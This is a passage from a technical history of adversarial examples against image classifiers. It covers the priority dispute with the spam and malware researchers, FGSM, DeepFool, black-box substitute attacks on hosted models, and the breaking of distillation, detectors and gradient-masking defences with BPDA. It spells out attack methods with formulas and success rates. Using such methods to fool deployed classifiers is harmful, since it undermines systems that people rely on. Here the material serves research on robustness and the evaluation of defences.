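The attack was also easier for other researchers to build on than the claim about random directions. Anyone with a trained network and its gradients could run the attack, get a number, and try to lower or raise it. To extend the claim about random directions, which the paper did not quantify, researchers would first have had to decide how to measure whether a set of pictures has a theme.

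The name probably helped too. Goodfellow says that he coined "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper, which used the term for images with a small, imperceptible change. By 2018 he preferred a wider definition from a blog post he had written with colleagues at OpenAI, which covered any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Under this definition the change needn't be small, and there needn't be an original image. The apple in the mesh bag therefore counts, because he had looked for a setting that would confuse the system. The attempt needn't succeed either. Otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare two defences. He also warned that the field had no agreed definition.

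### The dispute over who was first

On the wider definition, the spam of 2004 counts as adversarial examples, and Biggio and Roli call it that. They describe the belief that adversarial machine learning began in 2014 as the primary misconception about the field. They attribute the field's first work to Dalvi and colleagues, but also mention an earlier case in which Matsumoto and others fooled fingerprint readers with fingers moulded from a plastic-like material.

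Biggio's group begins the account of its discovery with a mistake by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who built a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity, which they thought was too complex for an attacker to invert. Biggio's group saw that an attacker didn't need to invert it, because the gradient gives the direction in which the detector's score changes fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable.

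Biggio and Roli describe the work of Szegedy's team as a "parallel discovery" that started from different premises. They mainly complain that deep network researchers then kept rediscovering ideas that security researchers had already published, such as attacking a stand-in model, or taking repeated gradient steps and projecting the result back into the permitted region.

Goodfellow agrees that Biggio's paper came out earlier in 2013 and Szegedy's late in the year, and he calls the two "concurrent work", citing the 2012 email. He had already put Dalvi and Biggio ahead of Szegedy in his Berkeley timeline, more than a year before Biggio and Roli published their history. The two sides differ over how much the older work counts. Goodfellow's 2018 timeline of defences begins with Szegedy's paper and mentions Dalvi and colleagues only in a parenthesis about securing convex models, which he considers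 very different from securing neural networks.

He has a point about defences, since a method that relies on a linear filter's fixed list of weights has no obvious counterpart in AlexNet. The distinction is less clear for attacks, because three of the six MNIST classifiers in the December paper were linear, and the same procedure fooled them.

Goodfellow also disagrees with Biggio and Roli about who first observed transfer. He credits Szegedy and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli claim the first such experiment for themselves, citing their surrogate attacks. Going by publication date, Biggio and Roli are right about transfer between two classifiers of the same kind. Transfer between networks with different numbers of layers and units was new in the December 2013 paper.

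Whoever deserves the credit, the older work was neglected. The December paper cites none of the security literature. Eleven months later, Shalizi wondered whether other kinds of classifier had the same weakness and suggested that somebody try a support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues had published that experiment the year before, but they posted no preprint until 2017, which probably contributed to the neglect.

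Machine learning conferences have since honoured both lines of work. AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) reports that ICML, another leading machine learning conference, gave the award to Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Laskov for a 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines. At ICLR in 2024, the December 2013 paper was runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award, behind a paper on generative models by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling. The chairs wrote that its idea "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks" and of defences against them. They did not mention the spam researchers, though the word "helped" leaves some room for their contribution.

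The argument continues. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (May 2026) called the 2014 start date a widespread misconception and listed several recent surveys that accept it. They also granted that the rest of computing took notice only from 2014.

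## 2014 to 2017: faster attacks, rival explanations and early defences

The attack of December 2013 was slow because it had to run an optimiser repeatedly for each image. A year later, three Google researchers, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, published an attack that needs only one gradient per image in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They argued that networks fail on these images because they behave too much like linear classifiers, which would also explain why one gradient is enough. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

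### The linearity argument and the fast gradient sign method

Start with a linear classifier, which scores an image $x$ by the weighted sum $w^\top x$. An attacker adds a change $\eta$ but may not alter any single value by more than $\varepsilon$. This limit is the perturbation budget, here measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The new score is

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts $\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative, so $\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. If there are $n$ values and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score grows by $\varepsilon m n$. A larger picture adds more terms to the sum without changing the ℓ∞ norm of $\eta$.

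A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values across its red, green and blue channels. In a simple example, these values run from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker changes each value by 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale. If the sign of every change matches the sign of its weight, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical movement is smaller by a factor of √150,528, roughly 388, which leaves about 0.0015. A mid-grey picture would typically score about 0.2 in either direction if the weights' signs were random. The aligned change can therefore affect the score more than the picture does, while random noise of the same size barely affects it, which fits the finding that Gaussian noise was harmless in the 2013 experiments.

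A network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss $J$ may be close to it:

$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct label. The gradient now plays the part that $w$ played before. Each pixel contributes its own change times its own entry in the gradient, so the attacker can settle the pixels one by one, and the best choice within the budget is

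$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as one training step. For a linear classifier, it gives the exact worst possible change. For a network, it works only if the loss keeps rising more or less steadily over the distance $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues expected that it would, because designers choose rectifiers and similar units for their near-linear behaviour, which makes networks easier to train.

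In their demonstration, GoogLeNet, a large Google network of 2014, labels a picture of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence and a copy altered with $\varepsilon = 0.007$ "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still used this example to explain the method.

On MNIST the budget was far larger, at 0.25, or a quarter of the range from black to white. People can see a change of this size but still read the digit easily. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images. A maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

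### Training on the fast attack

Cheap examples made it practical to train on them. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual loss with an even mixture of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM copy:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J\big(\theta,\, x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\, y\big)$$

In this method, called adversarial training, each training step computes new copies against the current network. On unaltered MNIST digits, it lowered the maxout network's error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs. The error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, as expected from the arithmetic of random signs.

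The 2013 paper lacked the measurement that this drop to 17.9% provides. The test is still weak, because it used the same one-step attack that the network was trained on. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, later listed this tendency to overfit to the attack used in training as a drawback of adversarial training. When the network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

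### Pockets, broad regions and tilted boundaries

In the 2013 paper, Szegedy and his co-authors guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets. Szegedy now helped to refute that guess. He and his colleagues took a handwritten 4, moved it along the FGSM direction by varying $\varepsilon$, and plotted the network's score for each digit. The scores were nearly piecewise linear in $\varepsilon$, and the network gave wrong answers over wide ranges of $\varepsilon$.

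Broad regions also help explain transfer. A change fools a network if it points even roughly along the gradient and goes far enough, so two networks with similar gradients will share many errors. To explain why they often agree on the same wrong label, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble one underlying linear classifier. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored template. When the maxout network and a simpler model both misclassified an image, the linear classifier chose the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of the shared mistakes.

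The RBF network got 55.4% of the FGSM images wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. But such shallow networks generalise badly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not get deep versions to fit their training data. They saw a conflict between making models easy to train and making them hard to fool. Combining models did not solve the problem either, as a committee of twelve maxout networks still got 91.1% of FGSM images wrong.

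The worked example also shows a weakness in the linear argument, because high dimension alone can't fully explain why small changes fool a network. More pixels add terms to the ordinary score as well as to the attacker's change. If pictures of two classes differ substantially in most of the pixels that carry weight, the gap between their scores also grows with $n$, and a change of 1/255 per value remains too small to close it.

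Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the formal argument unconvincing and showed that one can define classes of images on which linear models don't have the problem. They also objected that the changes that fool a linear classifier of 3s and 7s look quite different from those that fool GoogLeNet. In their own account, images lie near a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes correctly on the sheet but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet, so a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), which builds on this idea, describes the boundary as tilting along directions in which the data hardly vary.

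Tanay and Griffin attributed strong adversarial examples to overfitting. A linear classifier with very little regularisation tilts its boundary to fit the training data. As regularisation increases, the classifier approaches a rule that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average, where it is least vulnerable to adversarial examples. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) places their view closer to the 2013 account than to the linear explanation.

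Good evidence supports part of the linear view. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from each of 1,000 images to its adversarial copy and recorded the score of the wrong class. The score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Networks therefore behave nearly linearly between an image and its adversarial copy, but this does not explain why the two are so close, and Tanay and Griffin's objections on that point still stand.

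### Images that mean nothing to a person

In the same month as the FGSM paper, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Their "fooling images" were pictures that no person could recognise but that a network would label with near certainty, rather than altered versions of good pictures.

They generated the images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's outputs but not its gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class. It picks one of these at random, mutates it and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than that class's current best, it replaces it. One version of the algorithm mutates pixel values directly and produces images that look like television static. The other mutates a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce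 symmetry and repetition.

On MNIST, both versions soon produced images that look nothing like digits but that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. The static-like images reached a median confidence of only 21.59% over the 1,000 classes after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes reached 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, and many exceeded 99.99%.

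The patterned images often contain a hint of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the animal's orange and the blue of water. Many repeat one element, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often dropped a little. They inferred that the network relies more on small and middle-sized features than on an object's overall structure, since a real remote control has a limited number of rows of buttons.

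They tried the obvious defence on MNIST, retraining the network with an extra class for fooling images. The network learned to reject the old images, but the evolutionary algorithm still produced new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix that fooling a network did not require evolved images. They fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases. A linear classifier did so in 59.8% of cases and the RBF network in none. On this view, a near-linear model becomes more confident the further an input lies from its training data, and the stitching and the buttons are products of the evolutionary process. This explains the high confidence well enough but fits the ImageNet results less well. Static-like images mostly failed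 there and patterned ones succeeded, so the patterns seem to have contributed.

### More exact attacks

FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget even when a fraction would do, so it says little about how close an image is to being misclassified. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted a measurement of that distance. For a linear two-class score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, geometry gives it directly. The shortest way to the boundary runs at a right angle to it:

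$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the estimated class boundary, recomputes the gradient there, and repeats until the label changes. With many classes, it computes the distance to each class's boundary and moves toward the nearest. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image across the boundary.

The table gives the average length of the change to the image, measured in the ℓ2 norm and divided by the length of the image, and the time per image. L-BFGS is the attack from December 2013.

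| Network and data | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 0.11 s | 1.0 in 0.02 s | 0.25 in over 4 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1.1 s | 0.12 in 0.18 s | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 in 0.8 s | 0.047 in 0.08 s | not measured |

The GoogLeNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a 2015 laptop. Comparing perturbation sizes by ℓ2 norm puts FGSM at some disadvantage, because it is designed to keep the ℓ∞ norm small. Still, GoogLeNet would have seemed about 25 times as robust when tested with FGSM as when tested with DeepFool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that imprecise attacks could lead to wrong conclusions about robustness.

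A simpler improvement on FGSM, the basic iterative method, repeats it in small steps and clips the result to the perturbation budget after each one. Kurakin and colleagues describe it as a compromise between the slow, reliable L-BFGS attack and the fast, less reliable FGSM. Projected gradient descent, which later became the standard test of defences, is the same procedure from a random starting point.

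### Attacking a model through its answers

All of these attacks are white-box because they need the model's weights. In 2014, a company offering a classifier over the internet could still hope that keeping its weights private would protect it, although transfer suggested that an attacker could train a substitute model and attack that instead. Training a good substitute seemed to require a large labelled dataset. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) removed that requirement by using the target model's outputs as labels.

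The attacker begins with a few images of the right general kind and asks the target for their labels. It trains a substitute network on the answers. Then it uses the substitute's own gradient to make new images in places where more labels would be informative:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{\, x + \lambda\,\text{sgn}(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho \,\} \cup S_\rho$$

$S_\rho$ is the set of images after $\rho$ rounds, $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label that the target gave $x$, and $J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the gradient of the substitute's output for that label. Each round doubles the set by adding a copy of every image, shifted by $\lambda$ in the direction that changes the substitute's output. The attacker has the target label the new images, retrains the substitute, and repeats. Finally, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and sends the resulting images to the target.

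Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on its customers' data. They uploaded MNIST and received a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose design they couldn't see. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, they fooled it with 84.24% of their adversarial examples at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, they managed 78.72% with a substitute that was only 67% accurate, so a good attack evidently doesn't need a good copy of the target. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples after only 800 queries each.

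Security researchers had already developed much of this approach. Lowd and Meek's spammer had also worked from yes-or-no answers, and Biggio's group had attacked through a surrogate. The novelty was the combination of a deep network, a real remote service, no access to its training data, and few queries. Papernot's group extended the method to other kinds of classifier in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016). They found that neural networks and logistic regression could imitate support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers well enough, but not decision trees.

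The tests were limited because the hosted models all read digits, the changes to the images were easy to see, and the researchers had ordered the target models for their own account. Even so, secrecy looked much less useful as a defence afterwards. So did a class of defences that Papernot and colleagues named gradient masking, which hide or spoil the gradient that attacks follow but leave the model's errors in place. These defences don't stop an attacker who takes the gradient from a substitute model. Adversarial training with large perturbations held up better. When the researchers trained their own digit classifier on FGSM images at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, only 1.31% of the substitute's adversarial examples at that size fooled it.

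### Defensive distillation and its defeat

The most promising early defence came from an overlapping group. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for compressing a large network into a small one. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $Z_i$ into probabilities:

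$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Higher values pull the probabilities closer together. Defensive distillation trains a network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image, such as 60% "seven" and 40% "one" for a badly written 7. It then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, with those probabilities as labels. After training, the second network runs at a temperature of 1.

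Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to keep the second network from overfitting and make its output less sensitive to small changes. They tested it with their own earlier attack, which makes large changes to the most influential pixels, altering at most 112 values. For each of 100 images, they tried to make the network assign each of the nine wrong labels. At $T = 100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and training needed no new architecture. The gradients shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$.

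That last figure should have aroused suspicion, and Carlini and Wagner, both at Berkeley, explained it. Training at $T = 100$ divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. In one network their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax outputs a probability of almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. Its gradient is then so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, which leaves gradient-based attacks with no direction to follow. Biggio's group had seen a milder form of this problem in 2013, in small networks with overconfident outputs.

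To get around it, an attacker can work with the logits and skip the softmax. For a target class $t$, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack solves

$$\min_w \; \big\| \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1) - x \big\|_2^2 + c \cdot f\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\big)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the altered image $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$ has valid pixel values for any $w$. The term $f$ measures how far the target's logit is below the largest of the other logits. Once the target's logit exceeds the others by $\kappa$, $f$ stops falling and the optimiser only has to shrink the change. A binary search finds the smallest constant $c$ that works. The attack is similar in outline to the 2013 one, but the choice of $f$ greatly affected the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates, and the best gave changes about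 a third as large as the worst, which was the ordinary training loss that most earlier attackers had used.

The attack reached the chosen label for every image on distilled networks, as did its versions for two other measures of size. With randomly chosen targets, the average ℓ2 change was 2.2 on distilled MNIST networks against 1.76 on ordinary ones, and 0.60 against 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Distillation therefore helped somewhat on CIFAR-10, but a change of 0.60 spread over a small colour picture is still less than three grey levels per value. A higher temperature did not help either, as its correlation with the size of the change was −0.05. The older attack did fail more often as the temperature rose, so the original measurements were sound, but they reflected the attack's difficulties rather than the network's robustness.

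Dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax restores the gradient, so the L-BFGS attack works again. FGSM still failed with this change, and Carlini and Wagner said they couldn't explain why.

They also broke the defence by transfer, as Papernot and colleagues had already done with their substitute attack. Raising $\kappa$ makes an ordinary network misclassify the adversarial image with higher confidence, which makes the image more likely to fool other networks. At $\kappa = 40$, essentially every example made on an undefended network also fooled the distilled one. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) accordingly notes that distillation can be regarded as a form of gradient masking.

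Carlini and Wagner argued that a successful attack puts an upper limit on a network's robustness, but a failed attack doesn't prove the network robust, since the attack may just be poor. They asked designers of new defences to test them against a strong attack and to show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended model don't transfer to the defended one.

### Shared code and a public contest

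By 2016 a newcomer needed few resources to take part in this research. Trained ImageNet networks were free to download, and FGSM took under a tenth of a second per photograph. Stronger attacks took longer, but even Carlini and Wagner's never needed more than a few minutes per image. Writing the attack code correctly was harder, and a bug could make a weak defence look strong.

*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes CleverHans, a free software library with standard versions of the main attacks. The library is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's body language. Goodfellow likes to use the story to illustrate how algorithms can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Version 1.0.0 had five authors. The report on version 2.1.0, from 2018, has 26, at universities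 and companies on several continents, and covers eleven attacks and one defence, adversarial training. Users had to report the version number with their results, and the maintainers raised its first digit whenever a bug fix changed any benchmark figure.

*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (July 2017) listed five open-source packages for attacking learning systems, including one for text. Such packages let people outside the field use the methods. *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018), for instance, used the CleverHans library to mislead networks that identify which camera model took a photograph.

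Standard code made results comparable, but the CleverHans report went too far in claiming that high accuracy on its benchmarks meant a robust model. Kurakin and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, wrote in the same year that no set of attacks prepared in advance is sufficient, because a new attack may work in a way that the defender did not foresee. An attack of this kind had just defeated distillation.

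Their remedy was a contest at NIPS 2017, organised by Google Brain, in which competing attackers and defenders tested each other's methods. It had separate tracks for attacks that had to cause any error, attacks that had to produce a given label, and defences. Participants got 1,000 new photographs for development, labelled with ImageNet's classes so that they could reuse existing networks, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret. The organisers ran every attack on the secret photographs, with a limit of between 4 and 16 grey levels on the change to any pixel value, and every defence had to classify the results. The attackers could not query the defences. The contest was open to a wide range of people, and those who wrote the winners' chapter include a member of Yale's physics department, an employee of the music-app company Smule and a man who signed as an independent scholar.

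A team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks with a modified iterative FGSM. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong and colleagues (2017) based each step on a running total of past gradients, which keeps the search from overfitting to one network. They attacked eight networks at once so that the resulting images would fool other networks too. A Tsinghua team also won the defence track, which had 107 entrants. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao and colleagues (2017) trained a network to clean the image before classification, using examples from 14 kinds of attack.

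The score was an average over all submitted attacks, which made defences look stronger than they were, since a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the winning defence was very robust on average, but its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% against some attacks. It also benefited from being secret, as Kurakin and colleagues acknowledged that defences of this type fail when the attacker knows about them. Attackers later succeeded even without that knowledge. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a transfer attack that succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against a group of defences that included the contest's top three.

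## 2017 to 2020: broken defences and new rules for testing them

Clean accuracy is easy to measure by running the test images through a network and counting the right answers. For robust accuracy, an image counts as correct only if the network gets every permitted version of it right, and there are too many versions to try. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if each may move by up to 8 grey levels either way, the image has up to $17^{3072}$ versions. Researchers therefore run an attack and report the share of images on which it fails. That share is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave it far too high. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found that dozens of published defences had been overrated for this reason.

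### Training against the worst case

One defence of 2017 held up. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss $L$ the most. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images $x$ and labels $y$. The adversarial training of 2014 fits the same formula, using a single FGSM step to solve the inner problem approximately.

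Mądry and colleagues used a better answer, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. Take a pixel with grey level 100, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The random start might put it at 105. If the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter, the first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, but the limit is 108, so it stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Every pixel moves at once, and the attack recomputes the gradient after each step. (Despite the name, it climbs the loss.)

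For CIFAR-10, training ran seven PGD steps on each image against the current weights, then updated the weights on the altered image. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true worst case is the right one for minimising the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold for networks with rectifiers, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

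PGD raises the loss step by step, so it can get stuck at a local maximum well below the highest one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD, and therefore that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks.

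Making networks robust by training them against PGD required larger networks and lowered accuracy on clean images. Small networks that learned successfully with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. The large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after training against PGD.

Mądry's group released its networks and invited people to attack them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) were among those who tried, and the last row of the table gives their figure from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The budget was 8 grey levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

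| Test of the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD on an independently trained copy, then transfer | 64.2% |
| Retest by Athalye and colleagues | 47% |

The retest did not lower the original figure. Since each figure is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack, the lowest is the best estimate. By that estimate, the network still got more than half of the attacked images wrong, and Mądry and colleagues called the result "far from satisfactory". On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, their network kept 89.3% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts, compared with 93.2% against a single run of 40 steps.

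### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

Classifying adversarial examples correctly was so hard that many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers, each against up to three kinds of attacker. The weakest attacker doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows what kind of detector it is and trains a copy on other data. The strongest knows all the detector's weights.

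The strongest attacker has to fool a classifier and a detector at the same time. For several of the schemes, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". If the classifier has $N$ classes and logits $Z_F$, and the detector's output $Z_D$ is positive for suspicious images, the merged logits are

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

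$G$ returns the extra class when $Z_D$ is positive, because that class then has the largest logit, and returns an ordinary class when $Z_D$ is negative. An attack that makes $G$ return a chosen ordinary class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector, so Carlini and Wagner could run their 2016 ℓ2 attack on $G$ almost unchanged.

One detector was a second network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. On MNIST it caught 98% of the examples made by an attacker who ignored it. It caught none from the merged attack, which needed to change images only slightly more on average (2.31, up from 2.05). Another detector read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network and caught 99% of the examples from the weak attacks its inventors had tested it on. Carlini and Wagner then tried it on their own attack. Even when that attack ignored the detector, the best version they could train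 caught 81% of the examples and also rejected 28% of the clean images.

A third scheme, by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, used principal component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the data. The last, least important patterns contributed far more to adversarial MNIST digits than to clean ones. This was because the pixels in MNIST's black border are almost always exactly zero, and attacks had made them slightly positive. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

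Carlini and Wagner judged only one detector, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, "not completely broken". It runs the network many times with dropout switched on and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the examples made with the merged attack. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, the defence would have seemed partly successful. But they went on to sample several fixed versions of the random network and minimise the sum of the versions' losses. This attack worked 98% of the time, though on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than usual, which were still invisible.

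Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten detectors made a fully informed attacker's work no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data. Seven of the detectors had no released code, so the two researchers had to rewrite them before attacking them.

### Gradient masking, with a toy example

Many defences in this period, like defensive distillation, failed because of gradient masking. A small example shows how a defence can stop an attack without removing any errors. A picture has 100 pixels with values between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight of 1 or −1, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A picture of a cat scores 2. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.05 can lower the score by 100 × 0.05 = 5, to −3, so the classifier gets the picture wrong.

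Now the defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying, and the cat still scores 2. A tiny change to a pixel of 0.43 leaves the rounded value at 0.4, so the score doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The same is true of nearly every other pixel. FGSM adds the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it returns the picture unchanged. PGD stays at its random starting point. The defender can truthfully report that both attacks failed.

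But the attacker can still make the old change. If the pixel values are evenly spread between the tenths, half of them cross into the next rounding interval and change by a full 0.1 after rounding. The score then falls by 50 × 0.1 = 5, to −3, just as it did without rounding.

Athalye and colleagues found a general way to make this old change without knowing it in advance, which they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the image through the whole defence, including the rounding, but compute the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. In the example, this recovers the classifier's weights. For other steps without a usable gradient, they substitute a smooth function that behaves similarly.

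### Nine defences at one conference

They used it on the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Their attacks changed each image no more than the defence claimed to withstand. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built.

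Some defences contained a step with no gradient, such as rounding, which BPDA could get around. Others changed the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by averaging the gradient over many draws, a technique they call Expectation over Transformation. A third group first cleaned the image with a long loop of computation, which made the gradient vanish or explode. BPDA often worked against these too, by skipping the loop when computing the gradient.

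In the table, the claim is the defence's accuracy under the strongest attack its inventors tried, where a comparable figure exists. The dataset is CIFAR-10 unless the table names another.

| Defence | Claimed | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
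| Randomly switching off units | no comparable figure | 0% |
| Detection by distances to neighbouring points | no comparable figure | 5% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, a similar idea (MNIST) | no comparable figure | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training, at half the usual budget | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 46% | 47% |

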